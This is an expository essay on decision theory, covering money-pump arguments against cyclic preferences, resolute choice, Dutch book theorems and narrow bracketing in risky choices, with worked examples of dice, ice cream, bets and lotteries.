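Meacham's reason for rejecting independence comes from the Mere-Addition Paradox, a problem due to Derek Parfit. In Gustafsson's version, world A has a large number of people with excellent lives. World A+ has the same people, equally well off, and a great many more whose lives are just worth living. World Z has all the people in A+, but now everyone's life is barely worth living, though slightly better than the worst lives in A+, and the total welfare is higher. Many people have the preferences

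A ≻ Z ≻ A+ ≻ A.

Meacham uses smaller numbers. The first world has ten people at welfare 10, the second has the same ten at 10 plus another ten at 5, and the third has all twenty at 9. When all three worlds are available, the harms are 0, 40 and 10 units, so on his view we should choose the first.

Someone who has Gustafsson's strict cycle and compares worlds two at a time seems exploitable by the Upfront Money Pump, unless a strong form of origin essentialism is true. On this doctrine, which Gustafsson considers, a person could have come into existence only through the particular causal history that actually produced them. The trader in the pump would offer A less a fee, then Z, and then A+. The extra people in Z would exist because the agent accepted the second offer, while the extra people in A+ would exist because the agent refused the second and accepted the third. If the doctrine is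 true, these couldn't be the same people. But Z must contain the very people who would have existed in A+, so no trader could offer both in the same series. The pump would then be impossible, and Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences requires that it be possible.

He rejects the doctrine about origins because he thinks whatever is essential to a person should be the same in both directions of time. If the fundamental laws of nature don't distinguish between past and future, he argues, the fundamental laws of metaphysics shouldn't either. The doctrine would then imply that the way you will in fact die is the only way you could have died, which is implausible.

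The appeal to symmetry is questionable, since people find it much easier to imagine dying differently than having had different parents. The doctrine is also hard to believe on its own. Saul Kripke's better-known version ties a person to the sperm and egg she came from, and the same sperm and egg could have met through different histories. The stronger version seems to imply that Alice's parents would have had a different child if they had accepted one more cent before conceiving her.

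If the doctrine were true, it would also be a problem for the trades involving Alice. Before her conception, accepting or refusing the improvement would be part of the history that produced her, so S and V would contain different people. After her conception, the trader could no longer offer a world in which she never exists.

Whether this would stop the trader depends on what the other person values. Thornley distinguishes between narrow and wide person-affecting views. On a narrow view, we may create someone with a barely good life even if we could have created a different person with a wonderful life, but on a wide view, we have to create the better-off person. If S and V contained different people, someone with a narrow view would have no reason to pay a dollar to move from S to V. Someone with a wide view would still pay it and, if he considered each offer on its own, would still lose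 his 98 cents.

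## Agents who look ahead or keep to a plan

The gambler with the three dice lost money because she treated each offer as the last she would get. Suppose the trader tells her the whole sequence in advance. She starts with die A. He will offer her C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a small fee, and he will leave as soon as she refuses. She still prefers A to B, B to C, C to A, and A− (A less the fee) to B.

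She can reason back from the last offer to the first, which decision theorists call backward induction. At the last offer she would have B and would swap it for A−. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A−, and refusing it means keeping C. She prefers C to A, so she presumably also prefers C to A less a fee and would refuse the second offer. That makes the first offer a choice between C and A. She accepts C and refuses B, and the trader leaves. She has paid nothing and has a die she prefers to the one she started with.

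In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) has the trader charge for every swap. This changes little, since the agent pays once, for C, and stops. A longer series of offers doesn't help the trader either, as long as a refusal ends it. An agent who predicts her own choices correctly accepts the first swap only if she prefers its eventual result to what she already has, so she can't end up with her original die and less money. Frederic Schick made the point informally in 1986, writing that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders".

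Knowing the offers in advance doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids exploitation. Gustafsson describes "naive" agents, who pick a plan for its result without asking whether they will carry it out. If the gambler plans to swap twice and keep B, she accepts the first two offers, finds that she prefers A− to B, and pays. To avoid this, she has to predict that she would pay.

### A trader who repeats his offers

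In 1997 Rabinowicz found a scheme that works even on someone who looks ahead. The trader makes exactly three offers, and if she refuses one, he makes the same offer again at the next stage. She can no longer secure what she has by refusing. Her result depends only on how many swaps she makes. (In this simplified version, only the swap from B to A carries a fee.)

| Swaps she makes | She ends up with |
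|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A− |

She prefers each result to the one above it. At the third stage she will accept whatever the trader offers, because nothing comes after it. At the second stage she knows this, and she accepts because accepting means making one more swap in total than refusing. At the first stage she expects to accept both later offers, so accepting will lead to A− and refusing to B. She prefers A−, so she makes all three swaps and pays the fee. Rabinowicz proves that this happens with any number of stages, provided the fees never reverse her preferences.

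To reason this way, she has to believe that she would still choose well after a mistake. She concludes by backward induction that she should accept the first offer, but this requires predicting what she would do if she refused it. Refusing would be irrational, so it is unclear why she should trust herself to choose well afterwards.

Gustafsson shows how this doubt can stop the money pump. Suppose she predicts that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse both later ones and end up with C, but that if she refused it, she would accept both later offers and end up with B. Since she prefers B to C, it is rational for her to refuse the first offer, and she pays nothing. Her beliefs are consistent because she expects to act foolishly only after an irrational choice.

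Discussing backward induction in general, Rabinowicz suggested that in a short series of choices an agent could treat an earlier slip as an isolated mistake. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this works only for agents who start out firmly confident in themselves. Two refusals in a row would look more like a tendency to choose badly than a coincidence.

### Paying at the first offer

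Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by changing the order of the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Offer 2 |
| 2 | B | Offer 3 |
| 3 | C | A |

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A− and B, so she takes A−. She has paid to keep a die that she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

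Here the agent pays the trader and gets nothing in return, so a trade need not benefit her on its own. A myopic gambler would be safe from this trader. She would refuse to pay for her own die, refuse B because she prefers A, and then take C for free.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's proof needs only the weak assumption that the agent stays rational, and keeps trusting herself to be rational, as long as she hasn't yet made an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. She would then still trust herself at the second offer. Suppose that refusing this offer were rational too. She would expect to take C at the third offer, so refusing the second would get her C when she could have had B, which she prefers. Refusing the second offer is therefore irrational, and she would accept B. But then refusing the first offer would get her B when she could have had A−, which she prefers.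 So refusing the first offer is irrational as well.

The argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. The same proof doesn't work for repeated offers, because accepting the first offer leads to further choices. To show that refusing it is irrational, one would have to show that accepting it leads to A−. But if accepting were a mistake, she might do anything afterwards.

Rabinowicz had come close to this design in 2001. In his earlier scheme, the gambler can get her own die back with a bonus by making three swaps, but she refuses the first because she foresees that she won't complete the series. She misses a gain but loses no money. At the time, Rabinowicz thought that exploiting her would require the stronger assumption about trust.

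The loss can also be much larger than one small fee. In a longer version, the trader first asks for $1,000,000.02 to leave her with die A. If she refuses, he offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to A for three cents, B for two cents and C for one cent. At the last offer, she would pay one cent for C rather than keep A. She would therefore pay two cents for B at the offer before that, and three cents for A at the one before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, so she accepts the first one.

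This requires that, however much the dice cost, she would pay one cent more for A than for B, for B than for C, and for C than for A. Few people would keep these preferences while losing a million dollars. If her preferences hold only up to some lower price, the trader has to start at that price. He makes only one of the more than 100 million offers in the full series, but the others matter because she believes he would make them.

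### Avoiding results she would not have picked

The gambler could refuse the first offer because she would never have picked A− from the full list of results. Ahmed (2016) defends a rule like this, called self-regulation, in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*. As Gustafsson states the rule, the gambler should avoid, if she can, any option that might lead through rationally permitted choices to a result she would not have chosen directly from all those available. Cubitt and Sugden (2001) suggest a similar idea in *On money pumps*.

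She first needs a way to choose directly from A, A−, B and C, because whichever one she picks, she prefers another. Gustafsson uses a rule that excludes an option if and only if another available option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. She prefers A− only to B, and she prefers A to both A− and B, so the rule excludes A− and leaves A, B and C. Self-regulation therefore requires her to refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, and the trader has no other chance to charge her.

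Gustafsson replies that the proof about the Upfront Money Pump still applies to her, so refusing is irrational given her preferences. According to Gustafsson, Ahmed answers that even if she is irrational, nobody has exploited her. Gustafsson rightly dismisses this answer as irrelevant to whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences, but it does settle whether this trader can get her money.

John Cantwell designed a scheme in which the agent pays whatever she does. She first decides which of three choices to face: A− or B, B− or C, or C− or A, where the minus sign means that she gets the die but pays a fee. In each case she prefers the option with the fee, although another choice would have offered her the same die without it. But if she started with A, she may end up with C−, which she prefers to A, and the trader may have to give up a die to collect his fee. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore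 don't count this as exploitation.

Gustafsson's Self-Regulation Money Pump works better for the trader. Suppose she has a ticket that will give her one of the three dice, depending on where a fair roulette wheel stops. Before the spin, the trader offers to let her keep the ticket for $1 and promises to make no further offers if she accepts. If she refuses, he will offer after the spin to exchange the die she has won for a different one for $2.

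| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses both offers | A | B | C |
| She pays before the spin | A less $1 | B less $1 | C less $1 |
| She refuses, then swaps after the spin | C less $2 | A less $2 | B less $2 |

She prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. If these preferences hold even with a $2 fee, she will accept the swap whatever the colour. She knows this before the spin, so she is choosing between paying $1 now and paying $2 later. Either way she has an equal chance of each die, so she pays the $1. Self-regulation tells her to avoid results she would not have picked while she could have the ticket for free, but only if she can. It doesn't help here because both results are of that kind.

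This argument assumes that she compares the lotteries by the chances of each prize. If she compared them colour by colour, she would prefer the last row to the first, since she prefers what it gives her on red, blue and green. She would then presumably refuse to pay $1 now and gladly pay $2 after the spin. Gustafsson points out that her preferences make two plausible dominance principles contradict each other, and he takes this as another way to show that the preferences are irrational.

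### Resolute choice

The best-known defence is to make a plan and keep to it. Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent follows her plan even where she would have chosen differently without it. In the Upfront Money Pump, the gambler can plan to refuse all three offers, and if she keeps to that plan, she still has die A and all her money.

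It is harder to explain how she manages this at the third offer. She has A, the trader is offering C for nothing, and he will leave whether or not she accepts. Gustafsson finds six explanations in the literature and rejects all of them as defences of cyclic preferences.

| Why she keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| She acts against her preference for C | Choosing what she prefers less, all things considered, is irrational |
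| The plan changes her preferences | She has given up the cycle, so the argument against it has succeeded |
| The plan makes her unable to deviate | People can usually deviate from their plans |
| She has a second-order preference for being steadfast | This is one of the things her ordinary preferences should already cover |
| She cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake | Having made a decision in the past gives her no reason to follow it now |
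| She keeps to a plan unless she prefers to deviate | She prefers C to A, so she deviates |

One defence of acting against her preference is that following the plan gets her A, which is better than the A− she would have ended up with if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson answers that this is the wrong comparison by the third offer, because she can now choose between A and C. The plan's benefit explains why she adopted it, but she has already had that benefit.

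He also objects to plans that change her preferences or restrict her later choices. If she can do either at the start, she has an option that the trader's original scheme didn't include. Someone could also attach a cost to that option, and if the cost were higher than the trader's fee, she might prefer to pay the fee.

Rabinowicz denies that resolve always adds an option. He says a resolute agent still faces each choice when it comes and could deviate from her plan, so the sequence of choices is the same even though she responds to it differently. This seems right when all she has done is make up her mind. A gambler who intends to refuse a trader hasn't changed her situation, as she would by locking her die in a safe before he arrives.

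Even with perfect self-control, the gambler needs a plan worth following. Rabinowicz calls a preference cycle benign if the agent can still regard some option as worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if she can't. The gambler's cycle is benign if she would be content to choose A from the full list. If it is vicious, she finds no plan worth sticking to. McClennen avoids this difficulty by assuming that some option is always worth choosing.

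An aversion to being money pumped would also make her refuse the first offer. At that point she can still keep A, so the objection about sunk costs doesn't seem to apply yet. Gustafsson replies that nobody can pump her once she has refused, so her aversion would no longer affect her choices and she would take B at the second offer. She can foresee at the start that she will lose the chance to keep A for free, so he thinks she should already treat that loss as a sunk cost. Even if he is right about what it is rational to care about, her aversion still protects her from the trader, and she ends up with B and all her money.

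The last explanation in the table works better for preferential gaps. Like someone who follows the Caprice Rule, the woman with the egg and the album can refuse A− without acting against any preference.

### Whether what she could have had still matters

Most of these disagreements are ultimately about Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational depends only on what can still be reached. If it holds, the earlier offers and the gambler's plan don't matter at the third offer, and she should choose exactly as she would if someone had just given her die A and offered her C.

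The case for the principle is that she can't change the past, and a complete description of A and C should already include everything she cares about. If she still prefers C, she seems to have no reason to refuse it. McClennen objects that someone with the gambler's preferences who keeps to a plan does better, by her own standards, than someone who accepts the principle and pays the trader.

The principle is about what is rational, but the trader's success depends on what the gambler actually does. If her plans influence her later choices, her prediction that she would take C may be false. Rabinowicz proposes a "wise choice" that allows for this. A wise agent considers only the plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them, and picks one with a result worth choosing. If the gambler expects to keep to a plan of refusing everything, she can keep A. If she knows that she always gives in,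 she should reason by backward induction, and she will pay at once.

Rabinowicz thinks that being resolute depends on self-control. People have varying degrees of self-control, and usually more over short periods than long ones. He thinks it is good to have but that rationality doesn't require it, because a decision can be rational given what someone now believes about her future choices, even if she has little control over them.

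Rabinowicz compares a person at different times to a married couple with shared property. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. The wife swaps their A for C, the husband swaps C for B, and the wife pays to swap B back to A. The couple have lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz concludes that a sure loss over time doesn't by itself show that anyone was irrational. Preferences that expose someone to such a loss might still be well grounded, for example in comparisons along several dimensions.

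Gustafsson replies to a similar argument by Brian Hedden, who compares a person at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The players both defect because they want different things. The gambler has the same preferences at every offer and knows what she did earlier, so she should have no trouble cooperating with herself. This is also an important difference between her and the couple, and Rabinowicz acknowledges that her preferences stay the same. It makes her loss look more like the result of a fault in her preferences, though the fault could still be in how she chooses.

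Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that instrumental rationality is more permissive than expected utility theory. As Gustafsson reports her argument, money-pump arguments rely on two different standards for serving one's own ends. Under the first, the agent's end at each moment is to get what she then most prefers among the options still open, which supports backward induction. Under the second, her preferences among the options open at the start define her ends, which supports the complaint that she shouldn't end up with something worse than she could have had. Thoma argues that neither standard supports both parts of the money-pump argument.

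By the first standard, the gambler does well to take A−, because the only other result she expects to reach is B. The second standard counts against A−, but it also gives her a reason to keep to a plan, and if she does, she doesn't end up with A−. The argument against her works only if both standards apply to her at once.

Gustafsson says that if the gambler's preferences force her to violate one of two genuine standards, they are irrational, which is what the argument was meant to show. He adds that the standards never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility. But this argument works only if both standards apply to everyone. Someone who accepts just one of them can admit that the gambler violates the other without conceding that she has done anything wrong.

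Chrisoula Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) also defends cyclic preferences as rationally permissible. Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that Andreou agrees with the critics that rational agents don't foreseeably end up with results that are unambiguously bad by their own standards. But the usual argument against cyclic preferences also assumes that agents act on their preferences as each choice comes up. A defender can agree with the critics about foreseeably bad results and still reject that assumption, much as a resolute agent does.

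### Trades that make sense in any order

Dougherty tries to avoid relying on predictions about later choices. In his deluxe money pump, Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. Mr Whippee offers her three trades: strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, chocolate for her strawberry, and vanilla for her chocolate. He makes each offer whether or not she accepts the others.

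If she accepts all three, she again has one pint of each but less money. Yet each trade seems worth making whatever she does about the other two. Suppose she expects to accept the second and third. If she also accepts the first, she ends up with one pint of each and slightly less money. If she refuses it, she has two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and no strawberry. Accepting the first trade therefore gives her a pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and some money, and she prefers the strawberry. The same comparison favours each trade in all the other cases, so she doesn't need backward induction.

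Dougherty admits two limits to the argument. First, it doesn't apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but become consistent when she has at least two, or to options that can't come in several units, such as jobs. Second, the agent's choices must not influence each other. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept all three, and refusing it would cause her to refuse all three, she should compare those two results and refuse.

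He suggests that her choices will be independent if they don't change her preferences and she makes each one based only on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz think even this isn't enough. An early choice might make her less rational later, so that she perversely refuses a trade because she prefers to accept it.

A resolute Jones also avoids the loss. If she could decide on all three trades together, she would never accept all of them, because refusing them all leaves her with the same ice cream and more money. Mr Whippee profits only because she decides on each trade separately. The order of the trades doesn't matter here.

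### A single choice from all three options

In 2013 Gustafsson proposed replacing the money pump with a simpler point from the 1955 story, that if Mr. S. chooses once among the three jobs, he will prefer another to whichever he picks. On this view, the defect is that his preferences can't guide him to a stable choice, and his exploitability is only a symptom. Looking ahead or keeping to a plan doesn't help him, because he makes only one choice.

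Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that this assumes that preferences between pairs of options settle how someone should choose among three, which need not be so. When Maurice can stay home, visit Rome or go to the mountains, he may happily choose Rome, because it then seems cultured and not cowardly. Gustafsson had argued that one could stipulate that Mr. S. must choose something. Levy answers that forcing him to choose doesn't tell us what he prefers among three options, so it doesn't show that he must choose badly.

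Levy extends this to people without an excuse like Maurice's. If someone must treat "C when the alternative is A" and "C when the alternative is B" as the same, her preferences between pairs can be genuinely cyclic. She might still regard C differently when both A and B are available, and so be satisfied with A. Gustafsson could object that this difference shouldn't matter either, and the dispute would again be about which differences between outcomes count.

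In Rabinowicz's terms, Levy's reply is that the cycle may be benign. That answers the argument about a single choice, but it doesn't protect an agent from the Upfront Money Pump. In that pump she faces only two options at a time, so it doesn't matter whether she could have chosen happily from all the options at once. Conversely, an agent with a vicious cycle who chooses only once may be dissatisfied, but she hasn't lost any money.

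### Which agents pay

The table compares four ways the gambler could choose, given the same cyclic preferences. The resolute gambler in the last row can carry out a plan to refuse every offer.

| How she chooses | Standard offers | Repeated offers | Upfront Money Pump | Self-Regulation Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each offer as the last | Pays | Pays | Pays nothing | Pays $2 |
| Uses backward induction | Pays nothing | Pays | Pays | Pays $1 |
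| Regulates herself | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays $1 |
| Keeps to her plan | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

A trader who knows a gambler's preferences but not how she chooses might pick the wrong scheme. The Upfront Money Pump fails against a myopic gambler, and the standard offers fail against one who looks ahead. Repeated offers exploit both, provided the one who looks ahead would keep trusting herself after a mistake. To exploit a gambler who regulates herself, the trader needs lotteries as well as dice.

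A strict cycle therefore makes an agent exploitable if it decides each time by its preferences among the results it still expects to be able to reach. The agent can escape if an earlier plan governs its later choices, though it may then have to refuse something it prefers. An agent with preferential gaps but no cycles can escape more easily, by looking ahead and using its memory to break ties. An agent that ranks all the results consistently doesn't need a plan to be safe from any of these schemes, even if it is myopic, because every swap it prefers takes it further up the same ranking. (Infinite series of offers raise a separate problem.)

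## Bets, and where the shape of the utility function matters

The traders so far have exploited people's preferences, but a trader can also exploit their beliefs. The man who bought two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if it rained and the other paying $1 if it didn't, was certain to lose 20 cents.

Bruno de Finetti proved a general result about prices like these. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, called states, and an agent names a price for a $1 ticket on each of several events. Then either some assignment of probabilities to the states gives every event a probability equal to its price, or some combination of bets at those prices loses the agent money in every state.

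If the prices match some probabilities, every ticket's expected payout equals its price, so any combination of buying and selling has an expected gain of zero. A combination that lost in every state would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this half of the result to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

The other half has a geometric proof, which the rain tickets illustrate. We can write their payouts as a pair, (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The prices that match some probability of rain all lie on the line between those two points. The man's prices, (0.6, 0.6), lie off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The two points differ by 0.1 in each coordinate, so the trader sells him a tenth of each ticket. He pays 12 cents and collects 10, losing 2 cents whether or not it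 rains.

With more events, let q be the list of prices and v(s) the list of payouts in state s. Let c be the point nearest to q among all the weighted averages of the v(s), and let d = q − c. No v(s) can lie further in the direction of d than c does, because moving c a little towards it would then bring c closer to q. If the agent buys the amounts listed in d (and sells where they are negative), its gain in state s is

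d·(v(s) − q) = d·(v(s) − c) − d·d ≤ −d·d,

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. If q doesn't match any probabilities, d isn't zero, and the agent loses at least d·d in every state.

Some Dutch books work only if the agent sells as well as buys. Suppose a man will buy or sell $1 tickets at 30 cents for one horse, 30 cents for another, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays if either of them wins. A trader sells him the two single tickets for 60 cents and buys the joint ticket from him for 50. If either horse wins, the man collects a dollar on a single ticket and owes the trader a dollar on the joint one. If neither wins, no ticket pays. He loses 10 cents whichever horse wins the race.

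### What the agent has to accept

De Finetti's result implies a loss for the agent only if the agent will buy and sell bets at the same price, at any stake, and will accept a combination of bets whenever it accepts each of them.

If the man's prices for the rain tickets were 40 cents each, buying both would make him 20 cents richer. The trader could profit only by getting him to sell them, so someone who never sells is safe at those prices. So is someone who buys at 40 cents but sells only at 60. The encyclopedia credits Rowbottom with an ordinary reason for such a difference. A seller gets his money now and may have to pay later, while a buyer pays now and may have to wait for any payout.

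A large bet may frighten someone who would happily make a small one, so de Finetti limited the stakes. But Ramsey had already noticed that small stakes are a problem too, because people may have a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

Even the step from beliefs to prices assumes something. Suppose the man believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. The usual rule says that 60 cents is a fair price for the rain ticket because

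0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0.

But the 0.4 is one minus his degree of belief in rain. His actual degree of belief that it won't rain is 0.6. If he uses that instead, the expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents, and he won't pay more than 50 cents for either ticket. The trader can't make money by selling him both at 50 cents each, although his degrees of belief still add up to 1.2. Brian Hedden pointed out that the usual rule assumes the two degrees of belief add up to 1, which is part of what the Dutch book argument is supposed to establish.

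The assumption about combinations fails for ordinary reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He would pay $2 for either of two bets that might win him the price of a newspaper, but he won't take both, because then he might have to walk home.

Suppose a woman owns a pair of boots worth $100 to her, but a single boot is worth only $5. A trader asks to buy the left boot and then the right. If she prices each boot as a single boot, she sells each for $6 and gets $12 for the pair. If she considers what she'll have left, she wants at least $95 for the left boot, since selling it leaves her with a boot worth $5. She will then sell the right one for anything over $5. Whichever boot she sells first, a trader who wants both has to pay her at least $100.

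Tickets can also depend on each other in this way, since a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain together guarantee a dollar. The man would surely have refused if the trader had offered him both together for $1.20. Ramsey thought it absurd that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him".

David Christensen tried to avoid the problem by considering "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. For them, the value of two bets is the sum of their separate values. But this assumes something about what the agent values. The encyclopedia's objection is that any fault the Dutch book reveals then lies in the agent's beliefs and preferences taken together, and that the same beliefs might not harm someone with different preferences.

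How much the man's beliefs cost him also depends on who sets the prices. The post *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* proposes judging beliefs by how well they serve someone on average across the decisions he is likely to face. Suppose the trader picks a price for each rain ticket at random between nothing and $1, and the man buys whenever the price is below 60 cents. His average gain is 42 cents on the ticket that pays and −18 cents on the other, for a total of 24 cents. If his degree of belief in each outcome had been 0.5, his total would have been 37.5 − 12.5 = 25 cents. So on average he still makes money, but his beliefs cost him a cent, whether or not it rains.

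The post uses a theorem by Predd and colleagues to show that this holds generally. If someone's beliefs break the laws of probability, some set of beliefs that obeys those laws does better on average in every state. That seems a better reason to change one's beliefs than the possibility of meeting a clever bookmaker, though it depends on an assumption about which decisions are likely.

### Taking account of what one already holds

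An agent that maximises expected utility and judges each bet in the light of what it already holds can't be led to a certain loss by finitely many bets. Suppose a woman always prefers more money, and let u be her utility for her total wealth. Let W₀ be her wealth before any bets, which may vary from state to state, and let Wₖ be her wealth after the kth bet. She accepts a bet only if it doesn't lower her expected utility, so after n bets

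E[u(Wₙ)] ≥ E[u(Wₙ₋₁)] ≥ … ≥ E[u(W₀)].

If she now had less money in every state than she started with, her utility would be lower in every state and therefore lower on average, which contradicts the inequality.

The result holds whether she likes risk or hates it. She doesn't need backward induction, because each bet moves her up a single ranking or leaves her level, much as in the result about circuits of prices. She may also learn things between bets, provided she revises her probabilities by conditioning on what she has learned. The proof works only if the number of bets and her expected utilities are finite.

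### Judging each bet alone

Now suppose she judges each bet as if she had no others, which economists call narrow bracketing. She owns two tickets on the same coin toss, one that pays $100 on heads and one that pays $100 on tails. She dislikes risk and would sell either ticket for $45 if it were her only one. She therefore sells both for a total of $90 and gives up a certain $100.

A woman who likes risk would make the opposite mistake and pay more than $100 for the pair. Only risk-neutral agents, who value every gamble at its average payout, can safely judge each gamble alone when the trader may use gambles that depend on the same events. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) shows that most other agents who judge gambles this way can make dominated choices even when the gambles are unrelated, and that two decisions are enough.

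They start from an example that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. In their slightly reworded version, a person has to make two decisions and knows that both will count:

- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining £10
- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing £10

According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. Someone who does this and considers each decision separately will pick A and D.

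| Combination | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gains £2.40 | Loses £7.60 |
| B and C | Gains £2.50 | Loses £7.50 |

Choosing B and C gives the same chances as choosing A and D, with 10 pence more in each case. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 60% of people chose A and D for small sums of real money, and 73% did for large imaginary sums.

Strictly speaking, this isn't a Dutch book. Separate draws decide B and D, so someone who picks A and D may get lucky and do better than she would have with B and C. Together, A and D are dominated only in the sense that they give the same chances of smaller amounts than B and C. If a single draw decided both gambles, so that B paid exactly when D cost nothing, she would be certain to end up 10 pence worse off.

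Rabin and Weizsäcker's general result is that if adding a fixed sum to every prize in a gamble changes an agent's risk premium, there is a pair of independent decisions in which the agent picks a dominated combination when it judges each alone. The risk premium is the gamble's average payout minus the sure amount the agent considers just as good.

For example, suppose a woman's utility in each decision is the square root of the prize in dollars. A coin toss between $0 and $100 has an average utility of 5, so she values it at $25 and her risk premium is $25. If both prizes are $576 larger, their square roots are 24 and 26, so she values the toss at $625 and her risk premium is only $1. The trader offers her two choices.

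| Decision | Sure amount | Coin toss | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26 | $0 or $100 | $26 |
| 2 | $624 | $576 or $676 | The toss |

She ends up with $602 or $702. The opposite choices would have left her with $624 or $724, $22 more in each case. The trader has found one situation where she will give up a lot to avoid a risk and another where she will give up almost nothing to avoid the same risk, and she avoids it where doing so costs her more.

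This can't happen to someone with constant absolute risk aversion, who would give up the same amount to avoid a gamble whatever fixed sum one added to its prizes. Among expected utility maximisers, these are the people whose utility is a straight line or an exponential curve such as −e^(−rx). If X and Y are the results of independent gambles, then

E[e^(−r(X+Y))] = E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)],

so the choices that are best separately are also best together. (The heads and tails tickets would still catch someone with an exponential utility, because those gambles aren't independent.)

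Most utility functions that economists use do not have constant absolute risk aversion. Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that how much an agent can lose depends on how far its utility function is from the nearest function that does. They measure this distance in money, over a range of gains and losses, and show that a single pair of decisions can cost the agent almost that much or more. For most of the usual functions, the distance grows without limit as the range widens, though they acknowledge that people are less likely to consider decisions separately when the sums are enormous.

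If an agent cares partly about her total winnings and partly about each decision separately, some pair of decisions will lead her to a dominated choice unless she has constant absolute risk aversion. This is true however little weight she gives to the separate decisions.

None of these agents has a cycle or a gap in her preferences. Suppose two agents judge each bet in isolation, rank all gambles consistently, and face the same trader offering the same independent gambles. If one has a square-root utility function and the other an exponential one, the trader can exploit only the agent with square-root utility. Her loss depends on her judging each bet in isolation, but also on her utility for money, which determines whether the loss can happen and how large it can be.

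### How many people choose the dominated pair

Rabin and Weizsäcker ran a laboratory experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Each person saw one version of the choice. Everyone received £22 for attending. In the versions with real money, the experimenters added gains to this payment and subtracted losses from it. They had announced the payment a day earlier so that losses would feel more like losing one's own money.

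They also surveyed a representative sample of Americans, 1,292 of whom answered every question. All the sums were imaginary. The survey included the original choice, with $1,000 in place of £10, and three new pairs of decisions. The table shows how many people chose the dominated combination, first when they made two decisions and then when they chose from a list of the four possible combinations.

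| Version | Two decisions | Four combinations listed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small sums, real money | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory, small sums, imaginary | 34% | – |
| Laboratory, sums 100 times larger, imaginary | 54% | – |
| Survey, original choice (costs $10) | 66% | 6% |
| Survey, new pair with a possible loss in both decisions (costs $50 on average) | 50% | 29% |
| Survey, new pair with only gains overall (costs $50 on average) | 50% | – |
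| Survey, new pair with larger differences (costs $75 on average) | 40% | Under 5% |

The last column is the best evidence that people judged the decisions separately, since the available results were the same and only the presentation changed. The 29% is puzzling because those people chose an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing over an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this, and it suggests that some of the other dominated choices may also have had causes besides narrow bracketing.

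They estimate that people made about 89% of the survey decisions separately. That figure relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same preferences. A rougher calculation avoids this assumption by comparing two groups who faced the same combinations, presented differently. By that calculation, people who considered the total and preferred more money could account for at most 33% of the choices, however much preferences varied.

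Education and mathematical skill made little difference to how often people chose dominated combinations. Attitudes to risk mattered more. White respondents chose them 28% more often than non-white respondents, which Rabin and Weizsäcker attribute to non-white respondents being closer to risk-neutral rather than to differences in how respondents grouped the decisions.

### A ticket worth more than any prize

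An agent whose expected utilities are infinite can be exploited even if it takes account of everything it holds. Expected utilities can be infinite when utility is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

Suppose a man values every dollar equally, however many he has, and owns a ticket in a St Petersburg lottery. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Its expected value is

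½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is more than any finite sum. He therefore prefers such a ticket to any fixed amount of money.

Say his ticket pays $1,024. The trader offers to swap his winnings for a fresh ticket with every prize reduced by $1. The reduced ticket still has an infinite expected value, so he accepts, although it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of paying more than he gave up. He would have accepted no matter what the first ticket had paid, so he could have known from the start that he would swap a full ticket for a reduced one. The trader can repeat the swap after the next series of tosses.

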